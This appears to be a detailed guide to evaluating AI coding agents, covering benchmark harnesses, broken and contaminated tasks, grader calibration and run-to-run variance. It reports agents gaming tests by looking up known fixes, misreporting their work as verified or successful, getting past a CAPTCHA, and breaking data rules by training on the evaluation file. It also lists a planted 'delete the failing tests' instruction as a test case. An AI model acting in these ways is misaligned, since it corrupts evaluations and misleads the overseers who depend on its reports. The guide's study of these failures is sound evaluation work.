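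The harness often has the largest effect on a benchmark score. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that switching harnesses changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding tasks, by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Gemini 3 Pro scored 73.9% with the benchmark's own harness and 65.8% with Google's, according to results published by Snorkel AI. For open models, the hosting company also affects the score. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers short or rejected requests when they were busy, and it counted each rejected request as a wrong answer in its test of hosts.

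### How SWE-bench makes and grades a task

Many coding benchmarks reuse changes that programmers have already made. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from 12 popular Python projects. It kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. It then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

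The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the original fix, but not the tests that came with that fix. When the agent finishes, the evaluation harness applies its patch and runs two groups of tests. One group failed before the original fix and passed after it. The other passed both before and after, so a failure there means the patch has broken something. The patch succeeds only if every test passes, but it can differ from the original fix. If the export fault were a SWE-bench task, a hidden test might export a sheet of 1,001 rows.

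The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks. Some tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built a harder set, *SWE-Bench Pro*, for the data company Scale AI. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects, and the original fixes average 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines across fewer than two files in SWE-bench. Scale AI published 731 tasks and kept 858 private. The other 276 come from private code it bought from startups.

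### Broken tasks

In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but the issue never mentioned that name, so correct patches that used a different name failed. The audit covered only these harder tasks, and the roughly 82 faulty ones make up about a sixth of the full benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

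In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. The best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had audited the tasks in the meantime. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the process. An automated filter read each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, with access to the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task, and this review found 249, or 34.1%. The faults were mostly of four kinds:

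- **Overly strict tests** require details of implementation that the prompt does not specify, so they reject patches that work.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the hidden tests check and that a programmer could not reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested change, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

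Low-coverage tests raise scores and the other faults mostly lower them, so subtracting 30% from a published score would not correct it. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may have happened to meet an unstated requirement, submitted an incomplete fix that the tests did not catch, or had prior exposure to the original fix.

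The rise from 23.3% also overstates how much models improved. That figure matches GPT-5's score in Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* announcement, but Deng and colleagues report 41.8% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort on the same 731 tasks. The difference probably comes from settings such as the effort level and the limits on steps and cost.

Repairing a benchmark can change scores just as much. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, including one whose instructions asked for one database language while its tests expected another. The repairs raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness by 12.1 points, so scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1 are not comparable. Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench has used its version numbers to show how an update affects old results. Evaluators must rerun the tasks when the first number changes, but only need to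 regrade stored attempts when the second does. Morph, a software vendor, reports that Scale AI also released a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, a validated public set of 642 tasks, on 22 September 2026.

### Answers the model has seen or can look up

Contamination means that a model has had access to a benchmark's tasks or solutions. It can happen in training, because models learn from public code and discussions of it. In its February audit, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about Verified tasks. All could reproduce parts of some tasks or their fixes word for word. GPT-5.2 wrote out one complete fix when given only the task's identifier and a fragment of the issue.

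An agent can also find the answer during the test. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by Jain for the software company Cursor, used an AI auditor to read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that the agent had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successes. The agent usually found the fix on the public web, and less often in the project's version history, which came with the task and included later changes. When Cursor removed the history and blocked internet access except for downloading software packages, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while an older model, Opus 4.6, lost less than one point.

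The 63% figure overstates how much the model depended on retrieval. If 63% of the successes came from looking up the answer, those successes contributed about 55 points to the score, but blocking those sources lowered the score by only 14. Opus 4.8 evidently solved most of those tasks when it could not look up the fix, though it may have remembered some fixes from training.

Cursor sells its own coding model, Composer, which competes with Claude, and it promotes a private benchmark, CursorBench. But it reported a larger drop for Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%, than for Opus 4.8, which makes the finding more credible. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) objects that outsiders can't inspect CursorBench's tasks or rule out a selection that favours Cursor's agent. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later changes from the version history, but Cursor used copies made before that fix.

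Looking up a known fix is useful in ordinary work, but it won't help with a new fault in the spreadsheet program, because nobody has published a fix for it.

Estimating how much contamination inflates a particular score is hard. *Vibe Coding* (2026) treats the gap between Verified and Pro scores as a measure of inflation. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 95.0% on Verified and 80.0% on Pro. But Pro's tasks need much larger changes, which could explain much of the gap. Jarmak recommends using the same harness to compare each model's public score with its score on unpublished tasks of matched difficulty, though the matching is never perfect. Jarmak cites a study in which models did about three times as well on Verified as on comparison tasks, but the study had not established that the two sets were equally hard.

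### How computing resources change a score

Agents run programs, install libraries and execute tests, so their success also depends on the machine. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a February 2026 experiment that tested one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest set no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

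Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate barely changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above that level, the agent could use memory-intensive methods, and the success rate rose by almost 4 percentage points. On one statistics task, some models first installed several large data-science libraries. Under a tight limit, they ran out of memory before writing any code, while models that wrote the mathematics from scratch did not. The limit can therefore affect which model scores higher.

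The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match. Scores also vary by chance, and Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. By comparison, only 7.4 points separated first place from tenth on a Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard that Snorkel AI reproduced.

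Benchmarks that measure how much an agent speeds up a program are even more sensitive to hardware. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reran the official solutions to 740 tasks from such benchmarks on four types of cloud machine. In SWE-Perf, only 11 of 140 solutions met the benchmark's own validity rules in every run, compared with 411 of 498 in SWE-fficiency.

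### Do scores carry over to private code?

SWE-bench Pro allows a fairly direct comparison because Scale AI runs models on both the benchmark's public tasks and its 276 tasks from startups' private code. In the table, the figures for Claude Opus 4.1 are Scale AI's from 2025. The rest are later leaderboard results, reported by Morph for Muse Spark and by Wombatech for the other two models.

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Difference |
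|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | −4.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 23.4% | −22.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | −4.8 points |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | −10.0 points |

All four models did worse on private code, which could mean that the private tasks are harder, that the public ones have leaked, or both. It is harder to explain why Opus 4.5 dropped so much more than Opus 4.6. It was 6 points behind Opus 4.6 on public tasks and almost 24 behind on private ones. With 276 tasks, chance alone is unlikely to produce such a difference, though the run settings may have differed. A team that relied on the public scores would have seriously underestimated the gap between these two models on private code. Muse Spark, though, led both leaderboards in October 2026.

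Large companies have begun to build benchmarks from their own work. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from requests that Meta's developers had typed to a coding assistant, paired with tests that failed before the accepted change and passed after it. Five leading models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. Most of the code was in Hack, a language used mainly at Meta, and there was more refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and feature work than bug fixing. A Python benchmark made of bug reports covers little of this. Because Meta's benchmark has only 132 tasks, the 95% interval around each score is about 8 points either way, so the benchmark can separate the best model from the worst but not models with similar scores.

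People also use agents differently from how benchmarks test them. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) draws on 4,782 sessions from JetBrains programming tools. A third of the sessions had at least three user messages, and in those, people moved between asking about the code, planning, reviewing and making changes. SWE-bench does not test this back-and-forth. The difference matters more for a team choosing an assistant for its programmers than for the bug pipeline, whose agent receives one report and returns one patch.

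Two benchmarks with the same label can test different work. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compared 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks by how widely the original change was spread across the project, how much of it was new code, and how central the affected code was. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these properties. FeatBench and FeatureBench are both presented as tests of adding features, but FeatBench uses changes to existing functions, while FeatureBench has the agent restore deleted code. Across six combinations of model and harness, successful runs tended to involve changes that were less spread out and affected less central code. If the spreadsheet program's faults usually involve several components, the team should expect a lower success rate than the score on a benchmark of one-file fixes.

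A benchmark ranking can predict how tools will rank in real use on one measure but not on another. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) ranked AI code-review tools in two ways, by comparing their comments with experts' findings on 50 fixed pull requests and by observing how developers responded to their comments on more than 500,000 real pull requests. For precision, the share of a tool's comments that are worthwhile, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For F1, which also reflects the share of real problems a tool finds, the correlation was −0.05, so a tool's F1 rank on the fixed set was almost no help in predicting its F1 rank in use.

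### Making a shortlist and testing it

Public scores are useful for deciding which models to try. If one model solves 70% of a benchmark's tasks and another solves 30%, with the same benchmark version, harness and resources, the first is very probably better at that kind of work. A 2-point lead is no reason to choose one model over the other.

The team should take all its scores from one source that runs every model in the same way. Morph lists three figures that could each be taken as the best SWE-bench Pro score: 61.5% on Scale AI's public leaderboard, 51.5% on its private one, and 89.9% reported by a model's developer. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* gives equal weight to code changes, terminal tasks and questions about a codebase in its combined score, so the team should look mainly at the separate score for code changes. None of these benchmarks tests whether a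 model can sort bug reports, so they are little help in choosing a model for the classification step.

The team can then find out whether the public ranking holds for its own code:

1. Choose three or four models with clearly different public scores, including a cheap one.
2. Collect about 50 faults that developers fixed recently. As Jarmak explains, a task is safe from training contamination only if it became public after the model's training cutoff. Private code gives further protection, as long as nobody has sent it to a provider that trains on customers' data.
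3. Check that the sample resembles the agent's future work, including changes that involve several components. Shayanfar and colleagues advise keeping a list of the faults that have no usable tests, because dropping them unnoticed can make the set too easy.
4. Restore the code from before each fix, remove the later history and block access to the web.
5. Run every model in the harness and with the resource limits that the pipeline will use.

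Suppose three models have public scores of 80%, 72% and 50%, and fix 70%, 68% and 40% of the team's 50 faults. The ranking is the same, but the first model's lead is only one fault, so the team could reasonably choose the second if it is cheaper. If the first model had fixed only 52%, it would probably be the wrong choice. The team should then read its failed runs before deciding, since the cause might be a tool that the model can't use properly in this harness. In either case, the team should base its plans on the success rate measured on its own faults.

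Jarmak warns that a team may learn less from a few private tasks with poor tests than from a well-established public benchmark. A private set also loses its value as the team uses it to improve prompts and tools, because the team will keep whatever happens to work on those 50 faults. The team should therefore hold back some faults until the final comparison.

Offline tests can also miss problems that people notice quickly. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a candidate model that matched its predecessor on the existing benchmarks and did well in a live experiment. Internal testers then found that it sometimes inserted code in the wrong place, and the developers built a new benchmark to catch this. The spreadsheet team could have developers try the chosen model on new reports for a week, then add a test for each new kind of failure.

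## How is an evaluation harness built?

An evaluation harness is the software that gives a system its test tasks, records what happens, grades the results and adds them up. The spreadsheet team can start with the 50 old faults it used to compare models. It also needs a set of old reports for the classification step. The task for the export fault could look like this:

```
task:       export-over-1000-rows, version 1
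input:      "Export closes the program when a sheet has more than
            1,000 rows, and the file comes out empty."
start:      the code from before the fix, without later history
limits:     40 minutes, no internet
reference:  the patch that developers accepted
graders:    exporting 1,001 rows gives a file with the same 1,001 rows
            all existing tests still pass
            nothing outside the source and test folders has changed
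```

### Writing the tasks

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. Early changes to a system tend to have large effects, so a small set can detect them. Good sources are the bug tracker, support requests and the checks that developers do by hand before a release. Jarmak advises including a task if failure would have serious consequences, if the work is done often, or if success depends on several steps of tool use. A few tasks based on different faults cover more of the system's behavior than ten nearly identical formatting fixes.

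Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, found tasks for a coding assistant by interviewing programmers about work they had done that day or the day before. They also grouped anonymised summaries of real chats and wrote tasks for large groups that their set did not yet cover. If the spreadsheet team grouped its reports this way, it might find that a fifth of them concern printing, which none of its tasks cover.

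Two experts grading the same result independently should reach the same verdict. The agent also has to be able to find out everything the graders check.

Each task needs a reference solution, a working answer that passes all the graders. The team runs it before testing any agent. If the accepted patch for the export fault fails, the task or a grader is broken. Harbor, an open-source tool for testing agents, has an "Oracle" agent that only runs the reference solution. The team should also run the graders on the unpatched code, which has to fail. Neither check shows that the graders would accept a different but equally good fix, so the example task allows changes anywhere in the source folder, not only in the files the developers edited.

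### Running a trial

The harness starts a clean copy of the program for each trial, usually in a container with its own files and limits on memory and time. Anything left over from earlier trials can distort the result. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by previous ones. Shared machines can also cause failures that look like the agent's. If a server runs out of memory during ten trials, all ten can fail because of that one fault.

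The harness then gives the agent the report, with the same instructions and tools as in the live pipeline. It saves a transcript of every message, tool call and tool result. When the agent stops or reaches a limit, the harness runs the graders on the code the agent left.

After all the trials, the harness calculates the pass rate overall and for each task. The team needs both because, as Jarmak points out, a stable average can hide a complete failure on one important task. The number of trials per task depends on how small a change the team wants to detect.

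### Checking the software, not the agent's report

An agent's closing message is often wrong, so the harness exports a sheet of 1,001 rows even though reading the message would be simpler. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. In a separate set of 339 such claims, which agents had admitted after users challenged them, 69% overstated the agent's success. One agent reported that it had fixed missing tables in a database, but its new code discarded every command that would have created a table, and the user found the same errors after restarting the server.

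An agent's own tests can mislead it too. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 45 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that the model Kimi K3 failed in one harness. In 35 of them the agent finished with a report, and each time it claimed to have verified every requirement. One task was to design a game console whose simulated video output matched a reference pixel by pixel. The agent had no reference picture, so it built its own model of the console for comparison. It reached zero differences only by comparing frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the output. When the harness prompted it to check again, it repeated the comparison. The benchmark's grader found that 123 of the 61,440 pixels were wrong.

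A grader that reads only the transcript can repeat the agent's mistake. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents whose actions changed a database, so a program could check whether each task had succeeded. In nearly half of the failed airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed to have completed the action. Advani had five models, all now outdated, look for these false claims. The best score was 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the models had the full task specification. Confident closing messages made the models more likely to judge a task complete. The spreadsheet team's harness should therefore export the file and count the rows.

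### What each kind of grader can judge

| Grader | Use in the bug pipeline | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Exports a sheet and counts the rows; compares the component with a label; lists changed files | Rejects good answers in an unexpected form; cannot judge meaning |
| Model | Judges whether a message to the user explains the fix, or whether a patch contains unrelated changes | Verdicts can vary; may be misled by wording or apply criteria that nobody set |
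| Person | Labels severity; reads a sample of patches and of the other graders' verdicts | Slow and expensive; people get tired and disagree |

Code graders are fast, cheap and reproducible, so Anthropic recommends them wherever possible. But they can be too strict. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because a grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic corrected the grading and some unclear tasks, and used a less restrictive agent harness, the score rose to 95%.

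Human graders are often the standard for judging the other two kinds, but they are not always reliable. Podivilov and colleagues found grading long transcripts by hand exhausting and error-prone. In their informal trials, a model agreed with the human graders at least as well as the humans agreed with each other, but the researchers consider those trials too small to be conclusive.

Graders can also examine how the agent worked. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) recommends small behavioural tests, such as checking that an agent runs the validator after editing a build file. Anthropic warns that requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls penalises agents for finding good methods that the test's designers did not expect. The spreadsheet team can let the final state decide whether a patch passes and use behavioural tests to find out why the pass rate changed. However,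 a trial should fail regardless of the final state if the agent does something unacceptable, such as deleting a failing test.

### When 90% agreement means little

Before relying on a model grader, the team has to compare its verdicts with people's. The simplest measure is the share of items on which they agree, but this can be misleading when most items pass. In an example from Jarmak, two graders each pass 90 of 100 items and fail 10:

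| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 85 | 5 |
| **A fails** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 items. But if each had failed 10 items at random, they would both pass an item 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so chance alone would give agreement on 82. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the graders achieved:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

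A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If a person passes 98 of 100 patches and a grader passes all 100, they agree on 98%. The agreement expected by chance is also 98%, so kappa is 0. If both pass every patch, observed and chance agreement are both 100%, and kappa is undefined.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared the verdicts of 21 models with human labels on MT-Bench, a set of paired answers. Raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every model, and 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. They also found that a grader can be consistent and still biased, since two of the models gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated runs but clearly favoured answers in one position.

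Kappa becomes unstable when defects are very rare. Suppose two graders each fail two of 100 patches. If they fail different patches, they agree on 96 and kappa is −0.02. If they fail one patch in common, they agree on 98 and kappa is 0.49. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports kappas near or below zero despite high raw agreement, because most runs in its test contained no violation. No single kappa threshold suits every purpose. Teams should report kappa together with the share of items in each category.

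### Calibrating a model grader

The labels have to come first. Two developers can grade the same patches independently, discuss their disagreements, rewrite the grading rules, and repeat with new patches. If they can't apply the rules consistently, a model that agrees with one of them is only matching that person's habits.

The team then needs enough defects to test the grader. Jarmak describes a stream of 1,000 items with 950 routine passes, 30 borderline cases and 20 clear defects. A grader that passes everything is right on at least 95% of the items but catches no defects. A random sample of 100 items would contain about two defects, so missing one would change the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak suggests choosing 40 items of each kind instead. If borderline items count as acceptable, a grader that flags 32 of the 40 defects and 12 of the other 80 items has a detection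 rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 15%.

Rates from a balanced sample have to be reweighted to match the mix of items in live use. Suppose two of the 12 false alarms were on routine items and ten were on borderline ones. The false-alarm rates are then 5% for routine items and 25% for borderline ones, and in the full stream the grader would raise about 55 false alarms (950 × 5% + 30 × 25%), or 5.6% of the acceptable items. It would also catch 16 of the 20 defects, so less than a quarter of the items it flagged would be real defects.

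The team can use the same rates to correct a pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the share of outputs an imperfect grader passes is a biased estimate of the share that are good. If 70% of patches are good, and a grader passes 85% of good patches and 20% of bad ones, it will pass 65.5% of all patches (0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.20). To recover the true share of good patches, the team subtracts 20% from the measured pass rate and divides by the difference between the grader's two rates, which gives (65.5 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 70%. The rates have to come from patches similar to those in the test. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that errors in the human labels carry over into the correction.

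The labelled set should stay out of the grader's prompt and examples, or the grader may reproduce the labels. Jarmak also recommends testing for biases, for example by swapping the order of two answers, padding one with irrelevant detail, or adding a single defect to a good one. The team has to repeat the calibration when the grading model, the rules or the type of output changes.

Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, describe what can happen without calibration. Their pipeline turned questions into database queries, and a small model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether each query matched its question. When they later compared its verdicts with their own labels, kappa was 0.42 on a random sample. On a sample drawn mainly from queries it had flagged, kappa was 0.04, and the model had rejected 77% of the queries that people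 considered correct. Most of these errors occurred because the model treated legitimate codes in one column, such as "E" and "z", as invalid grades outside the range A to D.

Hiding the query results from the model raised kappa on the second sample to 0.37, but the model then missed 60% of the bad queries. Replacing it with a stronger open model, Qwen3.6-27B, raised kappa to 0.72. Adding graders helped only if they were good. When Liu and colleagues combined the weak model with a stronger one, the pair did worse than the stronger model alone, which had been right in 142 of the 154 cases where the two disagreed. Three strong models reached a kappa of 0.79 when the team accepted only unanimous verdicts, which left about 10% of cases for a person to judge.

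### Cases where the system should do nothing

A set made only of faults to fix rewards an agent that always edits code. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search in its Claude app, and built tests both for questions that needed a search and for questions the model could answer from what it knew. The bug pipeline needs reports for which the right patch is no patch:

- praise or a feature request sent through the bug form
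- a complaint about behaviour that is intended
- a report too vague to act on, for which the agent should ask a question
- a report that contains instructions to the agent, such as "delete the failing tests".

Cases where the agent should change nothing are easy to grade with code. Podivilov and colleagues use a checker that fails a trial if the agent modified any file outside an allowed list, and for these cases the list would be empty. The team should report these results separately from the results for real faults, since an agent that never edited anything would pass every case of this kind.

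Graders can also penalise an agent for stopping when it should. In one task that Li and colleagues ran, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out of a website. In three harnesses, it stopped and asked the user to solve the puzzle. Two of those runs ended there and scored zero. The third harness automatically prompted the agent to continue, and it then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version and got full marks. Many companies would prefer that the agent stop and ask. A task like this needs a written rule about what the agent may do, and its grader should accept a request for help as a pass.

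### Capability suites and regression suites

A capability suite contains tasks that the system often fails, so the team can use it to measure improvement. For the spreadsheet team, these tasks might involve faults that depend on timing or span several components, with a pass rate of perhaps 20% at first. A regression suite contains tasks that the system already handles, so its pass rate should stay near 100%. If that rate falls from 99% to 90%, a recent change probably broke something. A rise from 20% to 29% on the capability suite is progress if it is larger than chance would produce.

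When the agent passes a capability task in nearly every trial, the task moves to the regression suite. It no longer measures improvement, but it can still show whether a new prompt or model has made the agent worse. Even a perfect agent may not score 100%, because graders make errors. With 50 tasks and four trials each, a grader that wrongly fails 1% of good results will produce about two false failures.

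### Open-source tools

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation describes a general evaluation framework developed with Meridian Labs. A test in Inspect combines a dataset of inputs and expected results, a solver that produces the answers, and a scorer that grades them. The solver can be a single model call or a complete agent, including commercial ones such as Claude Code and Codex CLI. Inspect runs agents in isolated environments, limits their time, tokens and cost, and has a viewer for reading transcripts. It also includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

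When a model grades the answers in Inspect, it is the same model that the team is testing unless the team names another. If Inspect can't interpret the grader's verdict, it records the answer as unscored rather than as a failure, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*. A team that counted these cases as failures would blame the agent for the grader's errors.

LM Evaluation Harness, maintained by the research group EleutherAI, runs models on more than 60 standard academic benchmarks. Developers define tasks in short configuration files, and its prompts are public and versioned so that others can repeat a test. It suits a team that wants to compare open models or check that a compressed model still works as well as the original. It is less suitable for testing an agent that edits files.

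Harbor specialises in agents. Each task is a folder with instructions, an environment, tests and an optional solution, and the test script writes the score to a file. The tasks do not depend on Harbor, and Meridian Labs' *Task Format* describes an extension that runs them in Inspect. Either tool would suit the patch step of the bug pipeline. The classification step needs only a short script that sends 200 reports to the model and compares the records it returns with the labels.

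### Keeping the tasks useful

Tasks can be broken from the start or break later. Anthropic advises suspecting the task first when a strong model fails it in every one of many trials. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, found tasks in its own benchmark that asked agents to reach a certain score while the graders required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them. Faults like this are hard to see in a table of scores, so someone has to read transcripts regularly, including those of trials that passed.

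Reference answers need checking too. Liu and colleagues examined 106 expert-written queries from a public benchmark and judged 27 to be wrong. An independent annotator confirmed 23 of those 27. One query returned the youngest person when the question asked for the oldest.

A suite can also become too easy. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short, single-step tests did not capture the model's gains on longer tasks. When the pass rate on the spreadsheet team's capability suite approaches 100%, the suite needs harder faults.

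New tasks should come from failures in live use. If a user reports that a patch fixed export but lost the column headings, that report becomes a task once developers have fixed the fault. Jarmak recommends giving a changed task a new version number instead of editing it in place, because an easier task can make the system appear to improve. When the suite changes, the team should run the old and new versions side by side for a while. It should also keep the previous release of the pipeline working, because if that release suddenly fails too, the cause is probably the test environment.

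### Do evaluations slow early work?

Mullen and Gunderman, engineers at Google, advise against building an evaluation harness on the first day. They recommend following hunches until the agent is good enough to work on its own code, and only then adding tests, mainly to prevent it from getting worse. Anthropic recommends starting early, because writing test tasks forces a team to decide what counts as success and because evaluations are harder to build once a system is in use. But Anthropic began developing its own coding agent, Claude Code, with quick changes based on users' feedback, and added tests later.

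Waiting to build a harness makes sense when developers use the agent all day and notice its mistakes themselves, and when its purpose changes so often that tests would soon be obsolete. Those reasons don't apply to the bug pipeline, because its purpose is clear and nobody watches each record. The team also already has old reports with known fixes. Jarmak suggests five to ten tasks for a first version, which a developer could probably prepare in a few days. The team can leave model graders until it needs to check something that code can't.

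## How many runs does a test need when results vary?

If the spreadsheet team runs its harness twice on the same version of the pipeline, it will usually get different pass rates. The number of runs the team needs depends on how small a change it wants to detect and whether the result has to hold for faults outside the test set. The team also has to decide which success rate it cares about.

### Three success rates

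The ordinary success rate, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* do.

Suppose agent A always fixes the same half of the team's faults and never fixes the others, while agent B has a 50% chance of fixing each fault on each run. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. A's results are the same on every run, so its pass@3 and pass^3 are also 50%. For B, pass@3 is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% and pass^3 is 0.5³ = 12.5%.

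To estimate these rates, the team runs each task *m* times and counts the successes, *c*. With C(*a*, *b*) as the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the estimates for one task are

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

and the team averages them over all tasks. In the example record for writing patches, the agent had four trials on each of 50 faults. Suppose it fixed 25 faults every time, 13 three times, one once and 11 never. For a fault that it fixed three times, there are six ways to pick two of the four trials. Three of those pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 50%, and every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%. Over all 50 faults, pass@1 is 70%, pass@2 is 77% and pass^2 is 63%. Squaring the average rate would have given 49% for pass^2, which is wrong because the faults are not equally hard.

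Pass@k suits work where a person or a strong test suite can pick out the successful attempt. Pass^k suits a job that an agent must get right every time without supervision. The bug pipeline handles each report once, so the number of bad patches it will produce depends on pass@1. The other two rates indicate whether retrying would help, as it could with the 14 faults that the agent fixed only sometimes.

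### How much results vary

In a study published in February 2026, Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran all 500 tasks ten times with each combination, for 60,000 attempts in total. The scores of the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

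Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier. For all six pairs of model and harness, the standard deviation was at least as large at temperature 0 as at the recommended setting. In one example at temperature 0, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the fault.

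One of the models, DeepSWE-Preview, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5% in one harness. If every task had been equally hard, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 0.5%, so the model must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. A stronger model, Devstral 2, had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1% in the other harness.

Podivilov and colleagues found a similar mixture when they ran one agent five times on 32 test cases. It passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. On *SaaS-Bench*, an office software benchmark by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), taking the best of three attempts raised four models' average partial-credit scores by about 8 points.

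In September 2026, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka reported many more repetitions of a single task in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They had three agents, each on two models, improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late, and ran each combination 52 times. The score was the chance that the finished program would rank a late flight above a punctual one. The average scores of the six combinations differed by at most 0.0095, while the runs of a typical combination had a standard deviation of 0.0107. In a comparison of two agents on the same model with three runs each, the weaker agent would have come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

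Three runs were still useful for getting a better program, since keeping the best of three raised the median score by 0.0081. But ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on using data, for example by training on the evaluation file, and the seven highest scores were all among those ten. A team that kept the top score would often have chosen a program that broke the rules, so the comparison of best attempts excluded those ten runs first.

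### Calculating the number of runs

Suppose a team runs two systems *n* times each on the same tasks, and single-run scores have a standard deviation of σ. The average of *n* runs has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, and the difference between the two systems' averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/*n*).

To limit false alarms to 5%, the team counts a difference as real only if it is more than 1.96 of these standard deviations from zero. To detect a true gain of δ 80% of the time, δ has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond that limit. This gives

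δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/*n*)

and therefore

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ².

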